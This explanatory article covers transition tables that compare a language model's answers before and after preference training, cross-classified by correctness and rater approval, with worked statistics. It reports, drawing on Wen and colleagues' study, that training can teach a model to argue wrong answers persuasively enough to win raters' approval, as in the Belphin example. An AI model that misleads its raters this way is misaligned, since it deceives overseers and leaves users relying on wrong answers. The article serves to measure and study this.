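# Transition tables for answers before and after preference training

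## What is recorded when the same questions are answered and judged before and after training?

A transition table compares two versions of one language model on the same test questions, here the model before preference training (the earlier model) and after it (the later model). In preference training, a developer rewards the model for answers that people, or a program that imitates their judgements, prefer. Each question appears in the table once, classified by whether each version answered it correctly and whether a human rater approved each answer.

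The reason to build such a table is that a rise in approval is ambiguous. Suppose raters approve 60 of the earlier model's answers to 100 questions and 70 of the later model's. The later model may have put ten wrong answers right. It may instead have repeated its old wrong answers and argued ten of them well enough to get them past the raters. Or perhaps ten correct answers that raters used to turn down, because the explanation was muddled, now come with a clearer one. Approval goes from 60% to 70% in every case, and a developer who looks only at approval cannot tell which of these happened. (Real data will probably be a mixture, with some correct answers breaking along the way.)

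### Preference training and its raters

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the replies to train a reward model, which scores text by how much people would like it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The table works the same way for both kinds of training, since it uses only the answers from before and after.

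No step in this loop has to check whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison is often incorrect. It only has to be judged better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. In mathematics and a few other fields, developers can partly address this by building the comparisons from answers that a program has checked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which reports the main experiment with human raters on this question, distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the training process gives it. The score is derived from human judgements, so it reflects their mistakes.

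Wen and colleagues gave each rater three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that averages some 5,000 tokens, or close to 4,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about a quarter of an hour to read it, so the rater has to skim, search for keywords, or rely on the evidence in the model's argument. A rater working this way can miss a wrong answer that comes with a relevant-looking quotation.

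Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) give a related reason in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Annotators look for shortcuts, and fluency is easier to judge than factual accuracy. The researchers compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations and found that crowdworkers overlooked factual errors, and overlooked more of them when the text sounded assertive.

### The gold label, the verdict and the four states

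An item is one test question that both models answer. Every answer to it receives two separate judgements.

The gold label is the reference judgement of whether the answer is correct, made without the rater's limits of time or information. The reading questions that Wen and colleagues used come from the dataset *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Three or five people read each article in full, with no time limit, before answering, and their majority answer became the answer key. The dataset leaves out questions that most of these readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. A separate group saw the passage for 40 seconds and then had five seconds to choose an answer. Most of this group chose wrongly on about half of the final questions. The dataset's designers paid question writers a bonus for such questions, which make the material suitable for studying what hurried raters miss.

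Gold labels contain errors too. Pang and colleagues gave a sample of 367 questions to new readers, and the majority of those readers agreed with the key on 93.5% of them. Some of the disagreements must be mistakes by the new readers, and some may be errors in the key. In a transition table, an error in the key can misclassify both models' answers to the question.

The verdict is the rater's decision to approve the answer as correct or to reject it. Wen and colleagues had raters choose how confident they were that the answer was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Only a level above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

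Two judgements with two outcomes each give four possible states. One reading question from that experiment can illustrate all four. In the story, beings called Belphins govern the Earth, and the model must choose whether they are robots or an alien race. The answer marked correct is "robots".

| State | Gold label | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | correct | approved | The model chooses "robots" and the rater accepts its argument. |
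| CR | correct | rejected | The model chooses "robots" but argues badly, and the rater turns it down. |
| WA | wrong | approved | The model chooses "an alien race" with apt-looking quotations, and the rater accepts it. |
| WR | wrong | rejected | The model chooses "an alien race" with an irrelevant quotation, and the rater turns it down. |

The CA and CR examples are invented. The other two happened.

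The gold label in this task covers only the choice. If a model picks "robots" for a nonsensical reason, its answer is still correct, and a rater who rejects it because of the reason produces a CR. Grading the reasoning as well would take a second gold label and much more expert time.

The usual summary figures for a model come straight from the counts of the four states. With *N* items:

- accuracy = (CA + CR) / *N*, the share of answers that are correct;
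- approval rate = (CA + WA) / *N*, the share that raters approve;
- false positive rate = WA / (WA + WR), the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

If 100 answers divide into 45 CA, 10 CR, 15 WA and 30 WR, accuracy is 55%, the approval rate is 60%, and the false positive rate is 33% (15 of the 45 wrong answers). The first two rates are shares of all 100 answers, while the false positive rate is a share of the wrong answers only. Its denominator can also vary between papers. Wen and colleagues compute it only on items that both models answered wrongly, so that the two models' rates refer to the same questions.

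### One item from start to finish

The Belphin question illustrates the procedure. The earlier model received the passage, the question and the two options. It chose "an alien race" and supported this with a line in which a character insists that everybody is happy. The later model made the same choice. It argued that the Belphins come from another solar system and quoted the story to that effect.

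Next, a program can mark each answer right or wrong by comparing the choice with the gold label. The gold label here is "robots", so both answers are wrong.

Wen and colleagues showed each rater the question, the passage, the options and one model's answer with its argument, but did not reveal which model had written it. A rater who knew might expect better work from the trained model and judge accordingly. The researchers also assigned questions at random and never gave anyone the same question twice, because a person who has already spent three minutes on a passage is better placed to judge a second answer about it. The two verdicts on an item therefore come from different people.

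The rater of the earlier model's answer noticed that the quoted line did not show what the model claimed, and rejected the answer. The rater of the later model's answer accepted it, writing that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". The item was therefore WR before training and WA after. Rows stand for the earlier model and columns for the later one, so the item adds one to the cell in the WR row and WA column.

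In this case both models chose the same wrong option, the only one available. The original dataset has four options per question, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. When both answers to an item are wrong, only the argument can differ. In a test with more options or free-form answers, a move from WR to WA might also mean that the later model gave a more plausible wrong answer, so it would be worth recording the answer itself next to its state.

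### Refusals and partly correct answers

The four states require every answer to be marked correct or wrong. Models also decline to answer, hedge, or answer only part of the question, and graders treat these replies in different ways.

One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), asks for the day, month and year in which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018. If a model replies "October 2018", the answer is "not attempted" by the wording of the paper's definitions, because it neither contains the full reference answer nor contradicts it. However, in a check of answers by a human, the same paper counts replies that gave only the year as incorrect. The grading prompt of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another test of factual knowledge,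 has a separate grade for partial answers, which would apply to "October 2018". *Composition Collapse* (2026), which tests whether models can combine facts, counts an answer that omits a required part as incorrect.

Any of these rules can be sensible, but a four-state table needs one that marks each answer "correct" or "wrong". The same problem is more pronounced in programming tests. Wen and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes all its tests (34 on average), so a program that fails one test is counted as wrong, just like one that does not run.

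Refusals need more care, because training can change how often a model refuses. Suppose the earlier model had said it could not tell what the Belphins are, and the later model had chosen "an alien race" and won approval. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer that the rater rejected, this item moves from WR to WA, as the real one did, even though the model went from declining to guessing. An analyst could drop every item on which either model refuses, but then the set of remaining questions depends on how the models behaved. A third option is to give refusals their own state, which makes the table larger. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, comes close to this, since it never scores a declined answer as correct and reports declines separately from confident errors. Raters also need instructions on how to judge refusals, since some people will approve an honest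 "I don't know" and others will not.

The analyst should write down the chosen rule before anyone sees the answers, because someone who chooses afterwards can see which rule gives the more favorable table. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, for example, registered its scoring rubrics publicly before collecting data and lists the later departures from its plan.

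### Why both models get the same questions

If the earlier and later models were tested on different random samples of questions, their scores could differ just because one sample happened to be harder. About half of the questions in Pang and colleagues' dataset are hard, meaning that most hurried readers get them wrong. Suppose a model answers 80% of the easy questions correctly and 50% of the hard ones. Its expected score would be 66.5% on a sample of 100 questions with 55 easy ones and 63.5% on a sample with 45 easy ones, a three-point difference with no change in the model.

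When both models answer the same items, they face the same passages and the same tempting wrong options, so a hard question is equally hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for any score. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the rater approved the earlier model's answer to item *i* and 0 if not, and let $b_i$ be the same for the later model. The change in the approval rate is the average of the differences $b_i - a_i$, and the variance of that average, a measure of how far it would wander from one sample of questions to another, is

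$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{N}.$$

The covariance is positive when the two models' answers tend to be approved on the same items, as one would expect from two versions of one model. With separate samples of questions, the covariance term disappears and the first two terms remain in full. In Miller's worked example, where both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions cuts the variance by a third.

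Using the same questions removes only the differences in difficulty. One of the two raters may still be stricter than the other, and a model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently a second time.

A transition table needs shared questions for a more basic reason than precision. Two separate samples would still give an accuracy and an approval rate for each model, but they could not give an entry like the one for the Belphins, because each entry records the state of the same question before and after training. There are four possible states each time, so an entry can fall in any of sixteen cells. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems that write software, notes that an experiment has to preserve item-by-item differences from the start. Anyone who saves only the totals for each model would have to go back to the individual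 answers and verdicts to build the table.

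## What does each cell of the table mean, and how do the cells add up to the change in approval?

The sixteen-cell layout of the transition table is older than language models. Sociologists who interview the same people twice cross-tabulate the first replies against the second, and Levenson, in the encyclopedia article *Panel Studies*, calls the result a turnover table. When they follow two yes-or-no attributes at once, the table has sixteen cells. Levenson's example is a made-up survey of 671 married couples, in which husband and wife can each be for or against adding fluoride to the town's water at each of two interviews. Put the gold label in place of the husband's opinion and the verdict in place of the wife's, and you have a transition table. (The sociologists mostly wanted to know which attribute was driving the other, and *rethinking 16 fold table problem* (1977) revises the statistics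 for that purpose. Counting the cells requires none of this.)

The table below is an invented example with 200 items.

| Before \ after | CA | CR | WA | WR | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 56 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| CR | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| WA | 6 | 1 | 28 | 5 | 40 |
| WR | 7 | 3 | 24 | 26 | 60 |
| Total after | 83 | 18 | 64 | 35 | 200 |

The row and column totals (the margins) give each model's results separately. The earlier model answered 100 items correctly (70 + 30) and the later model 101 (83 + 18). Raters approved 110 of the earlier model's answers (70 + 40) and 147 of the later model's (83 + 64). The number of approved answers therefore rose by 37, and the number of correct answers rose by one.

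### The sixteen cells

An arrow goes from an item's state before training to its state after, so WR→WA is the cell in the WR row and the WA column. The last two columns of the next table show how one item in each cell changes the number of correct answers and the number of approved answers.

| Group | Cell | Items | What happened | Correct | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | CA→CA | 56 | Correct and approved both times | 0 | 0 |
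| Unchanged | CR→CR | 10 | Correct and rejected both times | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | WA→WA | 28 | Wrong both times, and both raters missed it | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | WR→WR | 26 | Wrong both times, and both raters caught it | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong to correct | WR→CA | 7 | Repaired, and newly approved | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong to correct | WA→CA | 6 | Repaired, with approval before and after | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong to correct | WR→CR | 3 | Repaired, but still rejected | +1 | 0 |
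| Wrong to correct | WA→CR | 1 | Repaired, and approval lost | +1 | −1 |
| Correct to wrong | CA→WR | 2 | Broken, and the rater caught it | −1 | −1 |
| Correct to wrong | CA→WA | 8 | Broken, and the rater missed it | −1 | 0 |
| Correct to wrong | CR→WR | 2 | Broken, with rejection before and after | −1 | 0 |
| Correct to wrong | CR→WA | 4 | Broken, and newly approved | −1 | +1 |
| Verdict only | CR→CA | 14 | Correct both times, approval gained | 0 | +1 |
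| Verdict only | CA→CR | 4 | Correct both times, approval lost | 0 | −1 |
| Verdict only | WR→WA | 24 | Wrong both times, approval gained | 0 | +1 |
| Verdict only | WA→WR | 5 | Wrong both times, approval lost | 0 | −1 |

The diagonal cells count the items whose verdict stayed the same, 120 of the 200. The answers to these items may still have changed, since the later model could have rewritten its whole argument and received the same verdict.

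If you ignore the verdicts, the sixteen cells form four blocks: 84 items that both models answered correctly (the both-correct set), 83 that both answered wrongly (the both-wrong set), 17 repaired and 16 broken. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) calls a broken answer "forgetting" and a repaired one "backward transfer". *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which is about image classifiers, calls them negative and positive flips. None of these terms depends on a rater's verdict, so each covers four cells of the transition table.

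Among the broken answers, the distinction between CA→WR and CA→WA matters most. Suppose the earlier model had answered "robots" to the Belphin question, with the rater's approval, and the later model had switched to "an alien race". If the new rater rejects the wrong answer, the item is CA→WR. Approval falls by one, which gives a developer who watches approval some sign of trouble. If the new rater accepts it, the item is CA→WA, and the approval count stays the same because both answers were approved. In the invented table, ten approved correct answers became wrong, and raters rejected two of the wrong answers.

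Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, illustrate the danger of new errors that users miss with the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a program that is more accurate overall (98% against 95%) but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where she has stopped checking. The researchers call an update compatible with a user if every correct answer that the user trusted is still correct afterwards. In a transition table, such an update would have zeros in both CA→WA and CA→WR. The match is loose because the doctor trusts the program on a whole group of patients, while each verdict in the table applies to a single answer.

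The same researchers built a game in which a player earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer herself. A broken answer therefore costs her the 4-cent reward if she catches it, and 20 cents if she misses it, because she also pays the 16-cent penalty. Halfway through the game, some players received an updated program that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%, but wrong on some objects that the old one had classified correctly. They scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the program.

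In the verdict-only cells, the rater's decision changes but the answer's correctness does not, as with the real Belphin item (WR→WA). These four cells hold 47 items, more than the 33 whose correctness changed. Some of these decisions would change even if the two answers were identical, because a different person judges each time.

### From the cells to the change in approval

The approved answers before training are the CA and WA rows, and the approved answers after it are the CA and WA columns. Four cells belong to both: CA→CA, CA→WA, WA→CA and WA→WA. In the invented table they hold 98 items, which count once in each total and cancel when one subtracts the totals. What remains is the four cells where an item gained approval, with 49 items, and the four where it lost approval, with 12. Pairing each cell with its reverse, and letting the name of a cell stand for the number of items in it,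 gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{change in approved items} = {} & (\mathrm{WR{\to}CA} - \mathrm{CA{\to}WR}) + (\mathrm{WR{\to}WA} - \mathrm{WA{\to}WR}) \\
& + (\mathrm{CR{\to}CA} - \mathrm{CA{\to}CR}) + (\mathrm{CR{\to}WA} - \mathrm{WA{\to}CR}).
\end{aligned}
$$

This is an identity. It holds for any transition table, whatever caused the moves. For the invented one it gives

$$
(7-2) + (24-5) + (14-4) + (4-1) = 5 + 19 + 10 + 3 = 37.
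$$

A gross flow is the number of items that move from one state to another. Each bracket is a net flow, the number that move one way minus the number that move back. Levenson illustrates the difference with a survey of young American men who had left school. Their employment rate rose from about 81% to 91% between 1963 and 1965, a net change of about ten points, but 19% of them changed status, with 14.0% finding work and 4.7% losing it.

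In words, the four net flows are:

- **WR↔CA, +5.** Wrong answers that raters rejected became correct answers that they approved. This is what a developer hopes is behind a rise in approval, and here it accounts for 5 items out of 37.
- **WR↔WA, +19.** The answers were wrong before and are wrong now, and raters approve more of them.
- **CR↔CA, +10.** The answers were correct all along, and raters accept more of them. For a user this is a real improvement, although accuracy doesn't register it, since a correct answer is of little use to someone who throws it away.
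- **CR↔WA, +3.** Correct answers that raters rejected became wrong answers that they approved. Approval goes up because accuracy went down.

It is tempting to turn these into shares of the gain and say that 51% of it (19 of 37) came from wrong answers. That works only as long as all four net flows have the same sign. If the CR↔CA flow had been −10 instead of +10, the total gain would have been 17, and the 19 items from WR↔WA would have been 112% of it. The counts themselves are safer to report. It also helps to give both gross flows, since 24 against 5 and 60 against 41 are the same net flow but suggest different amounts of churn. (Judging whether 24 against 5 is more than chance takes a paired test.)

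The identity also counts approvals of correct and wrong answers equally, although they have different consequences for someone who acts on them. Suppose someone relies on every answer that a rater approved and works out the rest herself, with the prices from Bansal and colleagues' game. With the earlier model, she would earn 4 cents on each of 70 correct answers and lose 16 cents on each of 40 wrong ones, for a loss of $3.60. With the later model, she would rely on 83 correct answers and 64 wrong ones, for a loss of $6.92. Approval rose by a third, but her loss grew by $3.32. If a missed error cost only as much as a correct answer earns, she would gain 30 items' worth of reward before training and 19 after it, a much smaller drop.

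### Movement that leaves approval unchanged

The cells CA→WA and WA→CA appear nowhere in the identity, and neither do CR→WR and WR→CR. Items in them change from correct to wrong or back while the verdict stays the same. To see their effect, one can write out the change in correct answers in the same way:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{change in correct items} = {} & (\mathrm{WR{\to}CA} - \mathrm{CA{\to}WR}) - (\mathrm{CR{\to}WA} - \mathrm{WA{\to}CR}) \\
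& + (\mathrm{WA{\to}CA} - \mathrm{CA{\to}WA}) + (\mathrm{WR{\to}CR} - \mathrm{CR{\to}WR}).
\end{aligned}
$$

With the invented numbers, the change in accuracy is 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1. The WR↔CA flow has the same sign in the approval and accuracy identities. The CR↔WA flow has opposite signs in them, so its three items raise approval and lower accuracy. The other two brackets in this sum affect only accuracy.

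The approval figure doesn't limit how large these accuracy-only flows can be. If ten more items moved from CA→CA to CA→WA, accuracy after training would fall from 101 to 91 while approval stayed at 147, and a developer without gold labels would have no way to notice.

Accuracy can also hide movement between cells. In the invented table, the number of correct answers rises by only one because 17 answers were repaired and 16 were broken. Of the 17 repaired answers, seven gained approval, six kept it, three stayed rejected, and one lost approval. Raters approved 12 of the 16 broken answers.

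Gains and losses can balance just as evenly in real models. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small language model on medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated tasks. Averaged over the tasks and two training runs, 3.56% of the test items went from correct to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to correct, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. This was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, so it does not show the effect of preference training, but the cells add up the same way. Whether such a balance is acceptable depends on the questions. Harmon and colleagues argue that facts are not interchangeable, so a model that forgets one US president does not make up for it by recalling another.

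### Where the newly approved wrong answers came from

After training, raters approve 64 wrong answers. Of these, 28 were also wrong and approved (WA) before training. The other 36 are new to the WA state. Before training, 24 of them were wrong and rejected (WR), and 12 were correct, with 8 approved (CA) and 4 rejected (CR).

The model was already wrong on the 24 questions before training, but raters used to notice. Reading the old and new arguments side by side, as with the Belphins, may show what changed the raters' verdict. On the 12 questions, the model was right before training and is now wrong, so the first step is to find out why its answer changed.

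After training, there are 36 approved wrong answers that were not there before. Of these, 28 are among the 49 items that gained approval (24 from WR and 4 from CR), so 57% of those items have wrong answers. The other 8 are from CA, where items already had an approved answer before training. They add nothing to the approval count, and an audit of only the newly approved items would miss them.

### Choosing a denominator

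A count such as the 24 items in WR→WA can be divided by several totals, all of them legitimate:

| Divide 24 by | Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 items | 12% | How much of the test made this move? |
| the 60 wrong answers that raters rejected before | 40% | How many of the wrong answers that raters used to catch now get past them? |
| the 64 wrong answers that raters approve after | 37.5% | How many of the wrong answers that get past raters now are ones they used to catch? |
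| the 83 items in the both-wrong set | 29% | When neither model knew the answer, how often did the verdict go from rejection to approval? |

The identity uses shares of all items because they add up. The four net flows are 2.5, 9.5, 5 and 1.5 percentage points, which sum to 18.5, the rise in approval from 55% to 73.5%. But these shares depend on how many items were in the starting state. If the earlier model had given only ten wrong answers that raters rejected, WR→WA could not exceed 5% of the 200 items, even if all ten moved to WA.

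Dividing by the row total removes that dependence, and it can reverse a comparison. More items moved from WR to WA than from CR to CA (24 against 14), but 47% of the rejected correct answers gained approval, against 40% of the rejected wrong ones. Levenson gives a real example from a study of voters in Elmira, New York, during the 1948 presidential campaign. Between August and October, 54 people went from Republican to undecided and only 22 from undecided to Republican. But there were over three times as many Republicans as undecided voters to begin with, so the 54 were only 12.3% of the Republicans, while the 22 were 16.2% of the undecided.

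The column total is the natural denominator for finding out where the later model's errors came from. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) use it for broken answers in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*. They trained the same grammar-analysis program twice with different random settings and counted the answers that the first version got right and the second got wrong. Whether scoring by sentence or by word showed more breakage depended on the denominator. These new errors were 3.67% of all sentences and 1.55% of all words, but they were 10.2% of the second version's sentence errors and 18.8% of its word errors.

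Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend reporting both the share of the old model's correct answers that stay correct and the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, because the first share is high for any very accurate model. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and the new model gets 990, and all ten remaining errors are on questions that the old model answered correctly. Then 98.9% of the old correct answers stayed correct, but all ten errors are new to the users. In the 200-item table the two shares are nearly equal, since the 16 broken answers are 16% of the 100 that were correct before and 16.2% of the 99 that are wrong after.

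Breakage is also difficult to compare between tests, because a harder test leaves more room for new errors. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the share of broken items by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate, which is the share expected to break if the two models' errors were independent. For the invented table, that product is 50% × 49.5%, or 24.75%, and the actual 8% is about a third of it. When Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, 6.4% of items broke on one dataset and 7.8% on a harder one. After the division, the figures were 30.5% and 31.9%, so most of the relative gap came from the difference in difficulty.

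The both-wrong set is useful because correctness is fixed. Of its 83 items, raters approved 33 of the earlier model's answers (28 + 5) and 52 of the later model's (28 + 24). The difference of 19 items is again the net flow from WR to WA. The false positive rate, as Wen and colleagues compute it, therefore rises by that flow divided by the size of the both-wrong set, or 23 percentage points. The same calculation on the both-correct set gives a net gain in approval of 10 items out of 84, or 12 percentage points.

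Medical statisticians make a similar split when they compare two programs that sort patients into risk categories. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes the method. Among patients who went on to have the illness or event, they subtract the share that the new program moved down from the share it moved up. They do the reverse for the other patients, then add the two results. A hospital study, *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index*, shows that very different results can give about the same sum. Measured against a third program, one program had results of 1% and 3%, and another had 72% and −67%, so both sums were about 0.04. The second program had put most patients in a higher risk category, whether or not they later returned to hospital. The study also warns that the sum is not a percentage,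 because its parts have different denominators. For the same reason, one should not subtract the 23 points on wrong answers from the 12 on correct ones and report the result as a change in the raters' judgement.

These shares are valid estimates only if the items are a random sample of the questions the analyst cares about. Wen and colleagues instead drew 200 questions on which their two models were both right or both wrong, balanced between those two outcomes, and 50 mixed questions, on which only one model was right. They then had to reweight the responses to estimate accuracy and approval for the full set. If mixed questions make up 16.5% of all questions, as in the invented table, but 20% of the sample, each should count as 0.825 of an item.

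Such weights change the 12%, the 40% and the 37.5%, because the denominator of each combines items from groups with different weights. They don't change the 29%, because every item in the both-wrong set has the same weight. An analyst with only the raw counts from a balanced sample can therefore still work out what happened within the both-wrong set, but needs the sampling proportions to calculate the terms of the identity.

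## Why are accuracy, approval and false positive rates not enough?

Each model's accuracy, approval rate and false positive rate, together with the number of items, are enough to calculate the margins of the transition table but not its cells. In the 200-item example, the earlier model has an accuracy of 50%, an approval rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 40%. It therefore gave 100 wrong answers, of which raters approved 40 (WA) and rejected 60 (WR). They approved 110 answers in all, so 70 of those were correct (CA), which leaves 30 correct answers that they rejected (CR). These are the row totals, and the same steps give the column totals for the later model.

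Call the 200-item table from the previous section Table A. Table B, also invented, has the same margins:

| Before \ after | CA | CR | WA | WR | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 58 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 70 |
| CR | 0 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| WA | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| WR | 25 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 |
| Total after | 83 | 18 | 64 | 35 | 200 |

In both tables, accuracy rises from 50% to 50.5%, approval from 55% to 73.5%, and the false positive rate over all wrong answers from 40.0% to 64.6%. But in Table A, 24 wrong answers that raters had rejected became wrong answers that they approved. Table B has no such cases, because verdicts changed only on questions where correctness also changed. In that table, 25 rejected wrong answers became correct, and 24 correct answers became wrong answers that raters approved.

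A developer would want to respond differently to the two. With Table A, the thing to study is why raters now accept arguments for answers that were wrong all along. With Table B, it is why the model now gets 24 questions wrong that it used to get right. (Table B is neater than real data would be, since two raters often disagree even about identical answers. A few items in the empty cells would not change the point.)

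### Nine missing numbers

In a table with 16 cells and a known total, only 15 cells can vary freely, because the last cell follows from the others. Knowing the row totals reduces that number by three, since the fourth row total follows from the overall total. Knowing the column totals reduces it by three more, which leaves nine free cells, or (4 − 1) × (4 − 1).

*Statistical Enumeration of Groups by Double Cosets* (2021) describes how to move between tables with the same margins by changing four cells at a time. In Table A, moving one item from WR→WA to WR→CA keeps the row total unchanged but leaves the WA column one short and the CA column one over. Moving another item from CA→CA to CA→WA corrects both columns. After 24 repetitions of both moves, WR→WA is empty, CA→WA has grown from 8 to 32, and every margin is unchanged.

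Chains of such moves connect all the tables that share a set of margins. The paper's example classifies 592 people by four eye colors and four hair colors, and more than 1.2 quadrillion tables share its row and column totals.

A bigger test does not solve the problem. Political scientists face the same problem when they estimate how many voters switched parties between two elections, because the ballot is secret and only the totals are public. *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie–Read power divergence* (Pavía and Forcina, 2026) points out that having more voters makes the margins more accurate but still does not identify the transition table. Their method assumes that the supporters of a given party switch at the same rates at every polling station, and finds the rates that best reproduce all the stations' totals.

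Nothing about the test is secret, so whoever ran it can match the two models' results question by question. An analyst could instead try to infer the transitions from marginal totals for each subject, but this would add an unnecessary assumption that rejected wrong answers become approved at the same rate in history as in chemistry.

### How far the margins narrow down a cell

The margins do set some limits. Let *r* be a cell's row total, *c* its column total, *x* its count and *N* the number of items. Every item in the cell belongs to both the row and the column, so *x* cannot exceed either total. For the lower limit, count the items that are in the row, the column or both. There are *r* + *c* − *x* of them, because adding the two totals counts the cell twice, and there cannot be more than *N*. Hence *x* is at least *r* + *c* − *N*, and of course it cannot be negative:

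$$\max(0,\ r + c - N) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(r,\ c).$$

Uhler and Richards state these bounds in *Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (2017) and include a table where both limits are informative. It covers 34 children of workers at a battery factory that used lead. Of these, 25 had fathers with poor hygiene and 19 had fathers with high exposure to lead, so between 10 and 19 must have had fathers with both. The actual number was 13.

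The bounds are much less helpful for WR→WA in the 200-item example. The row total of 60 and the column total of 64 add up to less than 200, so the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is 60. Anywhere from none to all of the wrong answers that raters used to reject may have become wrong answers that they approve. Every other cell also has a lower limit of zero, because even the largest row and column totals (70 and 83) add up to only 153.

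The margins don't even determine the direction of the net flow between WR and WA. At one extreme, all 60 items in the WR row move to WA and none move back. At the other, none move from WR to WA and 35 move from WA to WR, which would mean that raters had become better at catching answers that stayed wrong. The overall false positive rate rises from 40.0% to 64.6% in both cases.

The same formula applies to whole blocks of cells. The earlier model gave 100 wrong answers and the later one gave 99, so the number of questions they both got wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 99. The number of broken answers, which were right before and wrong after, could also be anywhere from 0 to 99.

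Margins for smaller groups of questions can tighten the limits. Suppose the 200-item test is half literature and half science, and literature has 55 of the 60 WR answers before training but only 10 of the 64 WA answers after it. Then at most 10 literature items and 5 science items can have moved from WR to WA, so the upper limit falls from 60 to 15.

Researchers apply such bounds to precinct results to estimate how different groups voted. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) notes that the bounds need no assumptions about how the data arose but are generally wide.

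### Why the false positive rate rises in both tables

Raters can approve a much larger share of wrong answers after training without changing their verdict on any answer that stayed wrong, because the model gets a different set of questions wrong. One can follow the false positive rate from the old set to the new one by removing the repaired questions, replacing the old verdicts on the remaining questions with the new ones, and then adding the broken questions.

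| Wrong answers counted | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| All of the earlier model's | 40 of 100 approved (40.0%) | 40 of 100 approved (40.0%) |
| The earlier model's, without the repaired questions | 33 of 83 (39.8%) | 40 of 75 (53.3%) |
| The later model's, on the same questions | 52 of 83 (62.7%) | 40 of 75 (53.3%) |
| All of the later model's | 64 of 99 (64.6%) | 64 of 99 (64.6%) |

Nearly all of the rise in Table A comes from the new verdicts, but none of the rise in Table B does. In Table B, removing the repaired questions adds 13.3 points, because raters had caught the error in all 25. Adding the broken questions contributes the other 11.3 points, because raters approved all 24 new wrong answers.

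Part of the rise in Table B therefore comes from an improvement. If training corrects errors that raters were already catching, the errors they miss make up a larger share of those that remain, so the false positive rate rises even if nothing else changes.

The two middle rows of the table cover the both-wrong set, which contains the same questions before and after training. When calculated only on this set, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, the false positive rate distinguishes the two cases, because it rises by 23 points in Table A and does not change in Table B.

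### What the restriction costs

The both-wrong set leaves out every newly broken answer. In Table B, 24 correct answers turned into wrong ones that raters approve, but the restricted rate is 53.3% both before and after training, so a developer who looked only at that rate might conclude that training did no harm. Users of the later model will also run into the new errors, so the overall rate of 64.6% is the relevant one for them. It makes sense to report the number of broken answers next to the restricted rate, along with how many of them raters approved (12 of 16 in Table A and all 24 in Table B).

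Restricting the comparison to questions that both models get wrong also overrepresents hard questions. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, which each model answers correctly 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each answers correctly half the time. If the two models' errors are independent within each group, both models will get about 4 easy questions and 25 hard ones wrong. Hard questions make up 50% of the test, 71% of either model's wrong answers and 86% of the both-wrong set. If raters also find errors harder to spot on hard questions, the restricted false positive rate will be higher than the rate for all wrong answers.

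A subtler problem is that training affects which questions are in the set, because a question is included only if the later model gets it wrong. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates by selecting data based on something the treatment could have affected. Coppock (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed American election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could include only officials who replied, which depended partly on the name. The two groups of replies may therefore come from different kinds of officials.

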